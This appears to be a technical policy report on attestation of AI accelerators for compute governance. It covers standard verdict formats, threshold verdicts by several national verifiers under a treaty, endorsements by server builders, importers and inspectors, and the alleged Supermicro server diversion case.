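*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that verifiers give a separate numerical rating to each of up to eight aspects of a device, including its hardware, executable code and configuration. The standard values from 2 to 31 are favourable, 32 to 95 are warnings, and 96 to 127 mean that the verifier has found a reason not to trust the device. Values of −1, 0 and 1 mean that it reached no conclusion. A regulator could apply the same rule to every vendor's chips, such as requiring favourable values for hardware, code and configuration.

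*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) puts the numbers in a signed token with the time and the identity of the verifier's software. The token can also include the complete evidence and, unlike NVIDIA's token, name the appraisal policy. Its overall status can be no better than its worst individual judgement. Veraison, the open-source verifier project, already has three software libraries for the format.

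Both proposals were still drafts in May 2026, and those versions were due to expire in November. The drafts standardise how a verifier reports its judgement, but not how it reaches that judgement. Voit and colleagues expect verifiers to publish the kinds of evaluation they perform, but treat proof of the reasoning behind a particular claim as out of scope.

### One fact from two vendors

Suppose a regulator wants to record that an accelerator is genuine, runs approved firmware and has debugging off. Debugging functions let engineers look inside a running chip, and some let them change what it does. One accelerator comes from NVIDIA, whose software turns the evidence into named claims. The other comes from an invented company, Vendor B, and answers with SPDM blocks, which the regulator's verifier appraises. The verifier could translate both into the proposed verdict format like this:

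| Fact | NVIDIA's claims | Vendor B's evidence | Regulator's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine chip | Certificate status is `valid` and the report's signature is verified | The signature matches a certificate chain that ends at Vendor B's root key | `hardware`: 2 |
| Approved firmware | `measres` is `success` | The firmware fingerprint in block 3 matches Vendor B's CoRIM file | `executables`: 3 |
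| Debugging off | `dbgstat` is `disabled` | Block 254 shows no active debug mode | `configuration`: 2 |

In shortened form, the resulting record is the same for both chips:

```
"accelerator": {
  "ear_status": "affirming",
  "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
    "hardware": 2,
    "executables": 3,
    "configuration": 2
  },
  "ear_appraisal_policy_ids":
    [ "https://regulator.example/policy/1" ]
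}
```

The record no longer shows which firmware version each chip runs or how much of the firmware the chip measured. Both chips get a 3 for `executables`, even though an NVIDIA report has 64 measurement records and Vendor B's verdict is based on a single fingerprint.

The loss is worse for debugging. None of the eight judgements is specifically about it, so the verifier has to include it under `configuration`. The original formats also differ in how much they can express:

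| State of debugging | SPDM, block 254 | EAT standard | NVIDIA's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| On now | Shown | `enabled` | `enabled` |
| Off now, but on earlier since the last start | Shown | `disabled` | `disabled` |
| Off since the last start | Shown | `disabled-since-boot` | `disabled` |
| Used at some time since the chip left manufacturing mode | Shown for invasive debugging | No value | No value |
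| Permanently off for everyone but the maker | No value | `disabled-permanently` | `disabled` |
| Permanently off for everyone | No value | `disabled-fully-and-permanently` | `disabled` |

Suppose the debugging field in Vendor B's block 254 contains 16, which is 10000 in binary. The 1 means that someone has used invasive debugging on the chip at least once since it left manufacturing mode, and the zeros mean that debugging is off now and has been since the last start. A cautious regulator would want to know this, because that person might have copied a key or altered the chip. NVIDIA's token would not show whether the same thing had happened to its GPU. The regulator's record does not distinguish a chip known to have been debugged from one whose history is unknown.

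A zero in the evidence can mean that something never happened or that the chip cannot report it, so the verifier has to read a companion field to find out which.

The regulator can recover most of what Vendor B reported. The token proposed by Fossati and colleagues allows extra claims, so the verifier could add the debugging history to it. The verifier could also attach the complete evidence for auditors, but everyone who received the record would then see any sensitive details. Neither step would supply information that NVIDIA's GPU never reported.

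### Adoption by chipmakers

NVIDIA uses parts of all three of the more mature formats. Its GPUs produce SPDM reports, and its verification tokens use some EAT claim names, such as `ueid` and `dbgstat`. However, 23 of the 31 claims that NVIDIA lists for each GPU are specific to NVIDIA and have names that begin with `x-nvidia-`. General EAT software could extract these claims but not interpret them.

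NVIDIA's reference values use both CoRIM and Software Identification (SWID) tags, an older format originally meant for tracking installed software. In April 2025, according to an IETF wiki page, the ConnectX-7 network card was the only product in NVIDIA's public service with CoRIM files, and everything else, including the GPUs, used SWID. NVIDIA expected to add CoRIM files for the BlueField-3 network card that month. Its current GPU claims still include a check that the reference files follow the SWID format.

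The ConnectX-7 file examined on the wiki page would have caused trouble for a general CoRIM verifier. It named no profile, and its reference values did not identify the product, so a verifier had to infer it from the filename. The file also had an outer wrapper that later CoRIM drafts had dropped, and one of its five values had no documented meaning for that card. BlueField-3 certificates have a similar problem. Because NVIDIA followed an early draft, they store firmware fingerprints under an identifier reserved for a different structure. A programmer could work around each of these problems in an afternoon, but every verifier would need the same workarounds.

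The other companies' work on the standards is better documented than their use of them in accelerators. Employees of NVIDIA, Arm and Huawei helped write the CoRIM draft, and an Intel employee helped write the proposal for verdicts. This shows that engineers from NVIDIA and Huawei can work on a shared format, which would matter if the United States and China ever had to verify each other's chips. The employees' work does not commit their employers to anything.

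AMD's and Intel's server processors each sign attestation reports in their own format, so a verifier needs separate code for each. Google's attestation tokens for protected virtual machines use some EAT names but mainly describe the virtual machine, not Google's accelerator, the TPU. Before approving an accelerator from AMD, Intel, Google or Huawei, a regulator should ask for the report format, the meaning of every measurement and a sample set of reference values. It could then have an outside team build a working verifier from those documents alone.

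### Shared names and shared meanings

Two makers can use the same name for different things. In the EAT standard, `oemid` identifies the maker of the hardware, while NVIDIA's list describes it as the maker of the firmware. This difference is harmless for an NVIDIA GPU, because NVIDIA makes both, but if an accelerator ran another company's firmware, a regulator could record the wrong manufacturer.

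Secure boot is a more serious case. NVIDIA's `secboot` claim shows only whether secure boot is on. The EAT standard's stricter `oemboot` claim is true only if the manufacturer authorised the software that started and nobody else, not even the device's owner, can replace the firmware or operating system. Many PCs let their owners add their own keys to secure boot, so a PC could correctly report that secure boot was on while running software its owner had signed. A regulator that treated the two claims as equivalent would wrongly conclude that the manufacturer had authorised that software.

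Other differences do not appear in either claim. One chip might refuse to run old firmware with a known flaw, while another runs any firmware its maker ever signed. Secure boot might cover every processor inside the accelerator or only the first to start.

The standards do not settle such questions. Lundblade and colleagues leave each relying party to learn how each verifier processes claims, and the IETF working group's charter excludes formats for appraisal policies. A regulator would therefore have to write its own definition, for instance that an accelerator has secure boot only if it refuses to run any firmware that is altered, outdated or signed by the accelerator's owner. A laboratory could try all three kinds on a sample of each vendor's chips, and the regulator's verifier would record "secure boot" only for models that refused them all.

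## Several verifiers and majority verdicts across countries

Once verifiers in different countries can read the same report, each can check the others' verdicts. A treaty body could then require a threshold verdict, which counts only if at least *k* of *n* verifiers agree. This rule protects against a dishonest verifier only if all the verifiers examine the same evidence. The IETF has received two proposals for using several verifiers, but only one has them all examine the same evidence.

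### Dividing the work or repeating it

An AI server contains processors, GPUs and network cards from different companies, and few verifiers can appraise them all. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the working group behind the RATS architecture, describes ways to divide the work. In one pattern, a lead verifier splits the server's evidence by component, sends each part to a verifier that specialises in it, and combines the results. In another, the evidence passes along a chain of verifiers, and each appraises the parts it can.

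Dividing the work has practical advantages, such as letting a chipmaker avoid sharing its reference values with an outside verifier. But only one verifier examines each component, and the draft has the verifiers "fully trust" each other. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised lead verifier is a single point of failure, and that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Adding verifiers in this way makes a false verdict more likely, because a lie by any one of them is enough to produce it. The same is true of Intel's composite attestation.

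In the earlier draft by Zhang and colleagues, which expired in April 2025, several verifiers appraise the same evidence, and the relying party decides how to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. Unlike the newer draft, this design addresses a dishonest verifier, because the other verifiers have seen the same evidence and can contradict a lie about it. The two drafts are easy to confuse because three of the earlier draft's five authors also worked on the newer one.

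### Forwarding only the favourable verdicts

Extra verifiers can make cheating easier if the operator delivers the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues describe an attester that gets a positive verdict from one verifier and a negative verdict from another, and shows the relying party only the positive one. Under the passport model, the relying party cannot tell from the positive verdict that the negative one exists.

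Suppose five verifiers each have an independent 10% chance of being corrupt and passing a bad chip. An operator who can try all five and needs only one pass succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% if there is only one verifier.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by extending the background-check model. The relying party chooses the random number, receives one report from the attester and sends it to every verifier. The verifiers return their verdicts directly to the relying party, so the operator cannot drop any. The relying party should also fix the list of verifiers in advance and record any missing verdicts. If it counted only the verdicts that arrived, an operator could benefit from knocking offline a verifier likely to rule against it.

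### A protocol for rival states

Suppose five countries have agreed to limit their AI training. Each runs a verifier, and the treaty requires three of the five to pass a chip. A check might go like this:

1. The countries agree on the verifiers' public keys and on a written appraisal policy with a version number.
2. Each verifier picks a random number and publishes a fingerprint of it. Once all five fingerprints are public, the verifiers reveal their numbers and combine them into one nonce.
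3. The operator passes the nonce to the chip, which signs one report. The operator sends the report to all five verifiers, and they compare fingerprints to confirm that they received the same file.
4. Each verifier appraises the report separately under the agreed policy. None publishes its verdict before a fixed time, so none can copy another's.
5. Each verifier signs a verdict that includes the nonce, the report's fingerprint, the policy version and the result of every check.
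6. The treaty body checks the signatures and records a pass if at least three verdicts are favourable. It keeps all five verdicts either way.

The fingerprints in step 2 commit each verifier to its number before it sees the others. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use the same method to fill random fields in a data centre's network traffic, so that neither the operator nor the inspector can hide messages there. They suggest combining the numbers with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

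Without the commitments, the last verifier to reveal its number could choose the result. If the other four numbers combined to 1010 and last month's nonce was 0111, the last verifier could announce 1101, because 1010 XOR 1101 = 0111. The operator could then replay last month's report. With the commitments, nobody can predict or choose the nonce as long as at least one verifier picks its number honestly and keeps it secret until the reveal. A verifier could still refuse to reveal its number, but the others could start again and record the refusal.

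The countries might prefer to have a central office distribute the evidence and collect the verdicts, but the office could then leave something out. *TeeDAO* (2026), a design for groups of servers with security hardware from different vendors, addresses a similar problem with the group's lead server. If the leader's proposal omits required evidence, the other members reject it and the system selects a new leader. A treaty could similarly let members replace the central office's staff if they omit required evidence.

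A country that runs its own verifier and receives the evidence can reach its own conclusion without a vote. The threshold verdict is more useful to countries that have no verifier and to a treaty body that needs a single finding to act on. It also makes leaks more likely, because five governments see details of the operator's systems. If each had an independent 10% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 41%.

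### Separate signatures or one joint signature

The simplest proof of a threshold verdict is a set of *k* separate signatures. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give pseudocode for counting such signatures on firmware updates. The code skips signers who are not on the authorised list or have already been counted, and approves the update once it has *k* valid signatures. Without the check for duplicates, one country could reach the threshold alone by signing repeatedly. For verdicts, the signatures must also cover the same report and policy, since three passes for three different chips do not make a majority for any of them.

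In a threshold signature scheme, the verifiers instead produce one signature together, using a private key of which each holds only a share. For a threshold of two, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone gives no information about the key, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. A threshold of three works the same way with a parabola.

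*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a scheme in which the signers never have to put the signing key together. Each uses its share of the key to compute part of a signature, and the parts from at least *k* signers combine into a complete signature that anyone can check with a single public key. Rival states would have to create the signing key jointly, because anyone who created it alone and handed out the shares could keep a copy.

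For a treaty, separate signatures are probably better than a joint one. Five of them take up only a few hundred bytes and show which countries passed the chip and which failed it, whereas a joint signature shows only that enough signers took part. A joint signature would be more useful for a device that can store just one public key.

The technology is also still being developed. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited submissions in January, and NIST was still hosting preview talks about them in October. Neither kind of proof helps if *k* signers are corrupt, since they can sign a verdict on a report they never examined.

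### The chance of a false pass

Let *p* be the probability that a verifier is corrupt, and suppose for now that the verifiers are independent. Corrupt verifiers pass a bad chip and honest ones fail it. The bad chip then gets at least *k* passes from *n* verifiers with probability

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* verifiers from *n*. If *p* is 0.1, a single verifier gives a 10% chance of a false pass. For three of five, the chance is

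10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.86%.

A higher *k* makes false passes rarer, but it also takes fewer absences to block a verdict. The last column below assumes that each verifier is unavailable with probability 0.1.

| Passes required | Chance that a bad chip passes | Chance that absences block a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
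| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates false passes but blocks 41% of verdicts. A corrupt government, unlike an absent one, is likely to stay that way, so 0.86% is the chance that a corrupt majority exists and can pass any bad chip it chooses, not the share of bad chips that are passed.

A verifier can appraise the report after its outage ends. If the treaty allows three days and outages on different days are independent, each verifier misses the deadline with probability 0.1³. The chance that outages block a unanimous verdict then falls from 41% to about 0.5%.

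A longer deadline does not help against a verifier that deliberately rejects good chips. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) describes this problem in cars, where electronic control units check one another's firmware. One rejection raises the alarm, so a single compromised unit can cause a false alarm. If each of five countries had an independent 10% chance of falsely rejecting a rival's chips, a unanimity rule would again fail 41% of the time, while the three-of-five rule would fail 0.86% of the time.

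### The endorser that all the verifiers share

All five verifiers rely on the chipmaker to certify the chips' keys. Suppose there is a probability *c* that the endorser is corrupt, so that a bad chip can send every verifier flawless false evidence. The bad chip then passes with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *P*.

If *c* is 2%, the results are as follows:

| Rule | Chance that a bad chip passes |
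|---|---|
| A single verifier | 11.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 2.001% |

No choice of *k* would bring the risk below 2%, even with a hundred more verifiers, because each would correctly confirm a signature from a key that the chipmaker should never have certified. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks that look independent.

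The three-of-five rule is still worth having because it removes about three-quarters of the risk of relying on a single verifier. After that, improving the endorser helps more than raising *k*. Halving *c* to 1% would cut the three-of-five risk to about 1.8%, which is lower than the risk under unanimity with the original endorser. These percentages are invented, and *c* could be much higher than 2% for a treaty between rivals, because their governments can put pressure on their own chipmakers.

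Running verifiers on hardware from several vendors does not remove the need to trust the accelerator's maker. *Proof of Trusted Execution* (2025), a proposal for blockchains, requires at least three families of security hardware to validate each block. This protects the checking against one bad vendor, although the design assumes that nobody can forge a vendor's attestation keys without breaking into that vendor's hardware. An accelerator has only one maker, so five verifiers on five different kinds of server would still depend on that maker's endorsement.

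### Allied states and shared software

In their slides *Handling multiple verifiers in RATS architecture*, Zhang, Labiod and colleagues (2024) credit the security of their scheme partly to the "Wisdom of Crowds". That effect depends on the members of the crowd making their mistakes independently. *VeriLLM* (2025), a method for checking the output of AI models, also assumes that each verifier is independently dishonest with a fixed probability. The assumption is easier to defend for VeriLLM because the system draws its verifiers at random from a larger population. Governments that sign a treaty have allies, so their verdicts may not be independent.

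Suppose some of the five verifiers belong to an alliance whose members always sign the same verdict. The alliance is corrupt with probability 0.1, and so is each of the other verifiers. Leaving the endorser aside, a bad chip passes with these probabilities:

| The five verifiers | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.86% | 0.046% | 0.001% |
| Two allies and three others | 2.8% | 0.28% | 0.01% |
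| Three allies and two others | 10% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

With three allies, the three-of-five rule is no better than a single verifier, because the alliance can reach the threshold alone, so *k* should be larger than the biggest alliance. The treaty could also require at least one pass from each side. With two pairs of allies and one neutral country, a plain three-of-five rule gives a 2.8% risk. Also requiring a pass from each pair cuts the risk to 1%, since both alliances would then have to be corrupt.

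Some governments are more likely than others to lie about a given chip. The United States would have a motive to pass bad American chips, and China would have a motive to fail good ones. A Chinese pass for an American chip is therefore strong evidence, while a Chinese failure is weak evidence unless China can show why the chip failed. For Huawei's chips the motives are reversed, so an American pass would be strong evidence.

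Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how two rival blocs that distrust each other could each build a security processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock down if their outputs differed. Countries outside the blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. Similarly, a neutral country can give more weight to a pass verdict from two verifiers if they are rivals rather than allies.

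Verifiers that run the same software can fail together, even when their governments are enemies. If all five countries run NVIDIA's open-source verifier, and there is a 1% chance that it has a bug that lets bad chips pass, the three-of-five risk rises from 2.8% to 3.8%. Adding a second program doesn't solve this, because one of the two must still run on at least three verifiers, and a bug in that one could produce three false passes. With three programs, split two, two and one, a bug in any one of them would produce at most two.

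In *TrustMee* (2026), the attester supplies the code that the verifier needs to check its evidence, so the verifier doesn't have to support every kind of device itself. This is convenient, but five countries that ran this code would all share any bug in it, and the code would come from the party being inspected.

### Who chooses *k*, and who can block a verdict

If a pass requires *k* of *n* votes, a country or alliance can block it by controlling at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes. When each country has one vote, a single country can block a pass only if the treaty requires unanimity. With a three-of-five rule, it takes three countries to block a pass.

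Aarne and Petrie discuss the same choice, but for approving new rules that AI chips would enforce. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because other states could otherwise combine against them. But a state with a veto can block the whole system until it gets what it wants. If states could veto verdicts, China could refuse to pass any American chips until Washington gave way on an unrelated dispute, and the United States could do the same to China.

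The damage from a malicious veto depends on what happens when a chip fails to get enough passes. If the treaty body sends inspectors, the veto mostly wastes their time, but if the chips switch off, whoever holds the veto can deliberately disable them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends caution with verification mechanisms that can also enforce the rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

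Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of firmware update, and a treaty could do this for verdicts too. A pass might require four of the five countries, two failing verdicts might trigger an inspection, and any penalty might need four votes after the inspectors report. No country could then block a pass or impose a penalty alone. The disadvantage is that no country could demand an inspection alone either, so a country with good evidence would have to convince at least one other.

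The members also have to choose the verifiers. Zhang and colleagues propose a "verifier manager" that recommends verifiers to each relying party, and recommends a verifier less often if its verdicts often differ from the majority's. This might exclude faulty services among companies that follow the same rules. Among rival states, the same rule would penalize an honest verifier that noticed something the others had missed, and states would have a reason to corrupt the manager. The treaty should therefore name the verifiers and include a procedure for replacing them.

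There is little experience to draw on for these questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for several governments to approve large training runs with a joint signature and rates them speculative. No prototype exists, and the open questions include how to choose the signatories and what to do if one does not respond. A joint verdict is technically easier because it needs no new hardware in the chip, but it raises the same two questions.

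### When honest verifiers disagree

Verifiers can reach different verdicts without anyone lying. Zhang and colleagues note that their reference values, endorsements or policies may differ. Suppose NVIDIA announces a flaw in a firmware version on Monday. Three of five countries update their reference values that day and fail a chip that still runs the old version. The other two don't update until Wednesday and pass the chip before then. The chip fails the majority vote, and each side may suspect the other of cheating.

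The agreed policy can prevent most such disputes by specifying the inputs as well as the rules. It could require all five verifiers to use the reference values and revocation data in force when they created the nonce, and give operators a fixed period to install updates. Appraisal would then be almost entirely mechanical, and the same inputs should always give the same result.

The countries should investigate a lone dissent even when the majority outvotes it. If China's verifier finds that the signature on a report is invalid, the other countries can repeat the calculation. If they get the same result, the chip should fail, even if four verifiers originally passed it. Voting makes more sense for questions that calculation cannot settle, such as whether a new flaw is serious enough to rule out a firmware version. The members could vote on such questions when they revise the policy, instead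 of arguing about each chip.

The members may still fail to agree on a revision. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the existing rules while negotiations continue. If an extension needs too few votes, one side could keep an outdated policy in force to protect its own chips. If it needs too many, a minority could let the policy expire and leave the verifiers with no rules to apply.

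## Endorsements by server builders, importers and inspectors

The chipmaker's certificate shows regulators that the key signing an accelerator's report belongs to a genuine chip, but not which server holds the chip, who imported it or whether it reached the licensed address. The companies and officials who handle the chip after its sale can sign statements about these facts. Deshpande and colleagues include parties that certify devices or check their compliance among the possible endorsers.

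Each party can truthfully vouch only for what it did or saw. A server builder knows which chips it installed in which machine, but not where the machine goes after delivery. An importer knows when and where it received the machine, and for which customer. An inspector can state that a machine at a particular address held a particular key on a particular day.

### Platform certificates

A platform certificate is a signed list of a computer's parts. The Trusted Computing Group published version 2.1 of the format in January 2026. The computer's manufacturer usually issues the first certificate, but anyone may issue one. The verifier's appraisal policy determines which issuers to trust.

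The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) describes an earlier version of the platform certificate, which can include a list of a machine's components. The issuer ties the list to one machine by naming the certificate of that machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip usually on the motherboard. A verifier can then challenge the TPM to prove that it holds the matching private key. The issuer must give the type, manufacturer and model of each component listed. Serial numbers and the list itself are optional, so a regulator would have to require both.

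Serial numbers are weak evidence because anyone can copy one onto a label. The builder should instead send each accelerator a random number to sign, then record a fingerprint of the key that signed it. A typical key fingerprint takes 64 or 96 characters, which fits in the 2020 format because issuers can add their own properties with values of up to 256 characters.

A reseller that changes the machine can issue a delta platform certificate, which lists only the parts added, modified or removed and refers to the certificate being amended. Several deltas can form a chain back to the builder's original certificate. But someone who removes an accelerator to smuggle it will not issue a delta, so the verifier has to detect the change some other way.

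Tools for this already exist. Dell sells servers with an "as-built" certificate that the buyer can check, and NIST has used Dell's tool and a similar one from Hewlett Packard Enterprise in a demonstration project. NSA Cybersecurity publishes a program called paccor that creates, signs and validates platform certificates, so an importer or a small regulator would not need to write its own.

Dell hired NCC Group to review its system for verifying server components, and *Secured Component Verification* (2021) describes the result. At the factory, a script collects identifiers from the server's components. Dell signs the list and stores it in the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration. The buyer starts the server from a trusted copy of an operating system, repeats the inventory and compares the new list with the signed one.

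The reviewers thought well of the cryptography, but the inventory included no challenge and response. The signed list contained an identity certificate only for the management controller, because most component makers did not yet offer strong attestation. A replacement part that reported a copied serial number could therefore have passed. Accelerators, the parts a regulator cares about most, avoid this weakness if they can sign a random number.

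The review also assumed that attackers would hold the server briefly in transit. Under an export licence, however, the buyer may cheat, so a regulator could not let the buyer run the check alone.

### Locally issued identities

An owner or regulator can also certify the accelerator's key. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, has a draft specification for this, with contributors from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Broadcom. The device stores the maker's certificate alongside others, each from a different organisation with its own root key. Whoever requests a report chooses which certificate comes with it.

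To get a new certificate, the device sends the issuer a request containing its public key. Under SPDM 1.3, the device signs this request only with the matching private key. The signature proves that something holds that key, but not that the holder is a genuine chip. Under the draft, the request therefore goes in an envelope with the issuer's random number, and the device signs the envelope with an attestation key whose certificate chain ends at the chipmaker's root. The issuer checks the envelope before signing the certificate.

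The issuer thus relies on the chipmaker's certificates only on the day it issues its own. If a thief copies the chipmaker's intermediate key a year later, the local certificates stay trustworthy, and any chips the thief invents will lack a local certificate. The envelope can rest on another organisation's certificate instead of the chipmaker's. An importer, for example, could rely on the builder's certificate, but it would inherit any mistake the builder had made.

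Some chips offer further protection. In Caliptra, an open-source security design, the owner can burn a random secret *e* into spare fuses after delivery. In outline, the chip then derives a new identity from

F(*s₀*, *e*),

where *s₀* is the secret from the factory. Someone who copied *s₀* at the factory cannot compute the new key without *e*. This also works against a chipmaker that kept *s₀* itself, which is otherwise one of the hardest abuses to detect. The regulator's inspector should write *e*, since an operator working with the chipmaker could pass it on. A hidden function in the chip that revealed *e* would defeat the protection.

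The draft still has only placeholders for its instructions on loading certificates into a device. A regulator does not need to wait for these instructions, because a certificate works just as well when stored on the regulator's own server.

A regulator could also run its own endorser, as Birkholz and colleagues foresee device owners doing, and issue certificates for the chips it has licensed. A customs officer or another country's verifier could then use the regulator's public key alone to check that a chip was licensed, which a private list of enrolled keys would not allow. The regulator would have to protect its signing key, because a thief who copied it could certify any smuggled chip as licensed.

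### Repair, resale and moved boards

These endorsements fail in different circumstances:

| Event | Platform certificate | Local certificate for an accelerator's key | Inspector's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement of one accelerator | Wrong until someone issues a delta | The new accelerator needs its own | Lacks the new key |
| Replacement of the motherboard | Needs reissuing, because the TPM is new | Still works | Shows the old TPM |
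| Move of the accelerators to another server | Wrong for both servers | Still works | Out of date |
| Firmware update | Still valid | Fails if the certified key depends on the firmware | Still matches, if it lists a key that survives updates |
| Resale or shipment abroad | Still valid | Usually still works | Out of date, but the keys still match |

Resale is the most troublesome case for a regulator because the platform certificate can stay valid after a sale even when everything works as intended. The certificate does not identify the owner, and it normally lasts for the machine's whole working life. A regulator that runs its own endorser could issue one-year certificates and renew them only after checking again who has the chip and where it is.

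A local issuer can also choose a key that depends on the owner's settings, so that the certificate stops working if a new owner changes them. The Open Compute Project calls this deactivation. It is reversible because restoring the old settings restores the old key, so a regulator that wants to withdraw a certificate permanently must publish a revocation list.

### One server with eight accelerators

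NVIDIA has a configuration template for a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight NVIDIA GPUs, which expects the evidence about the server platform to come from the builder or integrator. Suppose a builder assembles a server of this kind for export. *T* is the TPM's key, *K1* to *K8* are the accelerators' keys, and the dates are invented:

| Date | Signer | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chipmaker | Nine certificates, for *K1* to *K8* and for a spare accelerator, *K9* |
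| Manufacture | TPM maker | One certificate for *T* |
| 3 March | Builder | Platform certificate: the machine with *T* contains *K1* to *K8* |
| 20 March | Importer | Receipt: the machine arrived at a named warehouse for a named customer, and all nine keys answered a challenge |
| 2 April | Importer | Delta certificate: *K9* has replaced *K3*, which was faulty |
| 10 June | Inspector | Inspection record: at the licensed data centre, *T*, *K1*, *K2* and *K4* to *K9* answered |

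The builder and importer could automate much of this. For example, the management interface of NVIDIA's switch systems can already return an individual component's certificate chain.

The regulator's verifier later sends the server a random number and compares the answers with these records:

| Finding | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| *K5* does not answer | A fault, a removal, or an operator withholding the answer |
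| An unlisted key with a valid chipmaker's certificate answers instead of *K5* | An undeclared repair or a swap |
| All eight accelerators answer, but *T* does not | A new motherboard, or a move to another server |
| *K5* answers from two servers at once | A copied key, or one operator forwarding challenges to another |
| The serial numbers match, but the keys do not | Relabelled parts, or software that reports false numbers |
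| The builder's list includes *K5*, but the importer's does not | A loss in transit, or a false statement by one of them |

The dated statements also help investigators narrow the search. If *K5* answered at the importer's warehouse in March but not at the data centre in June, it disappeared after import, so investigators can start with the importer, the carrier and the customer. With only the builder's certificate, they would have to suspect the builder as well.

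Responses from all nine keys don't prove that the chips are in one machine. Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices in which a lead component reports the layout of the whole, but here the operator would control that component. As with enrolment, an inspector has to disconnect the server first to rule out forwarding.

### The Supermicro case

Like chipmakers, builders and importers earn money from sales, and some of their staff may be willing to cheat. The best-documented allegations concern the servers of Supermicro, an American company. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises a March 2026 indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

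Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, with false papers naming it as the end user. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

According to the indictment, the conspirators filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team during an audit in August 2025. They later set out some of the same replicas for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, and the men allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen and move serial-number stickers.

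Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, as China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports. The plea is not a finding against the other two defendants, Liaw and Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and will go on trial in March 2027, according to Fortune (2026). The Justice Department described Chang as a fugitive when it announced the charges. The indictment does not name Supermicro, though the company has received a grand jury subpoena.

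If the allegations are true, they show that a sticker is weak evidence that a server is genuine. Inspectors would have exposed the dummies if they had switched on a few servers and asked the accelerators to sign a random number, which a replica cannot do. Even if only half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, a random sample of seven would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%).

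Signed statements from the companies might have helped less, because the builder could have truthfully certified which GPUs it put in each server, and the buyer could have truthfully signed for the servers before sending them on. The builder's certificates would mainly have helped inspectors know which keys to ask for.

The case also raises doubts about whether endorsers are independent of each other. Like verifiers in allied countries, a builder and its customer are a weak check on each other if one group of conspirators has people in both, as prosecutors allege here. Agreement between a builder and its regular customer should therefore count for less than agreement between companies that do no other business together. Importers can also come under suspicion when no builder is involved, as Megaspeed has, though there has been no finding against it.

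### The shortage of inspectors

Government inspectors earn nothing from the sale, but governments have few inspectors. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judges on-site inspections effective but too costly for all but high-risk exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar expects it would still be short of resources with the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it in fiscal year 2027. Private auditors could take on some of the work, but the United States has no system for accrediting them. A regulator that created one would have to decide who pays the auditors, as Gujarat did.

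Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage, and an operator could now use AI to generate the footage. Avellar suggests using location pings as a routine check and a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Pings provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, where the dummies in the Supermicro case allegedly stood. An importer's receipt with fresh signatures from the chips would partly fill that gap, though someone would have to unpack the servers and switch them on.

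Inspectors can be careless, and operators can bribe them. If an inspector must submit the accelerators' signatures on random numbers that the regulator chose that morning, a supervisor can at least confirm that the genuine keys produced them. The regulator must still trust the inspector about the address, unless the visit includes a location ping or a second inspector from elsewhere.

### The chip's root of trust

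Builders, importers and inspectors can detect a swapped or missing chip, but an accelerator with a hidden mode would pass all their challenges. Their signed statements could all be true while the chip sent the regulator false reports about its firmware.

A server builder cannot inspect an accelerator's root of trust any better than the regulator can, so it can only repeat the chipmaker's assurance.

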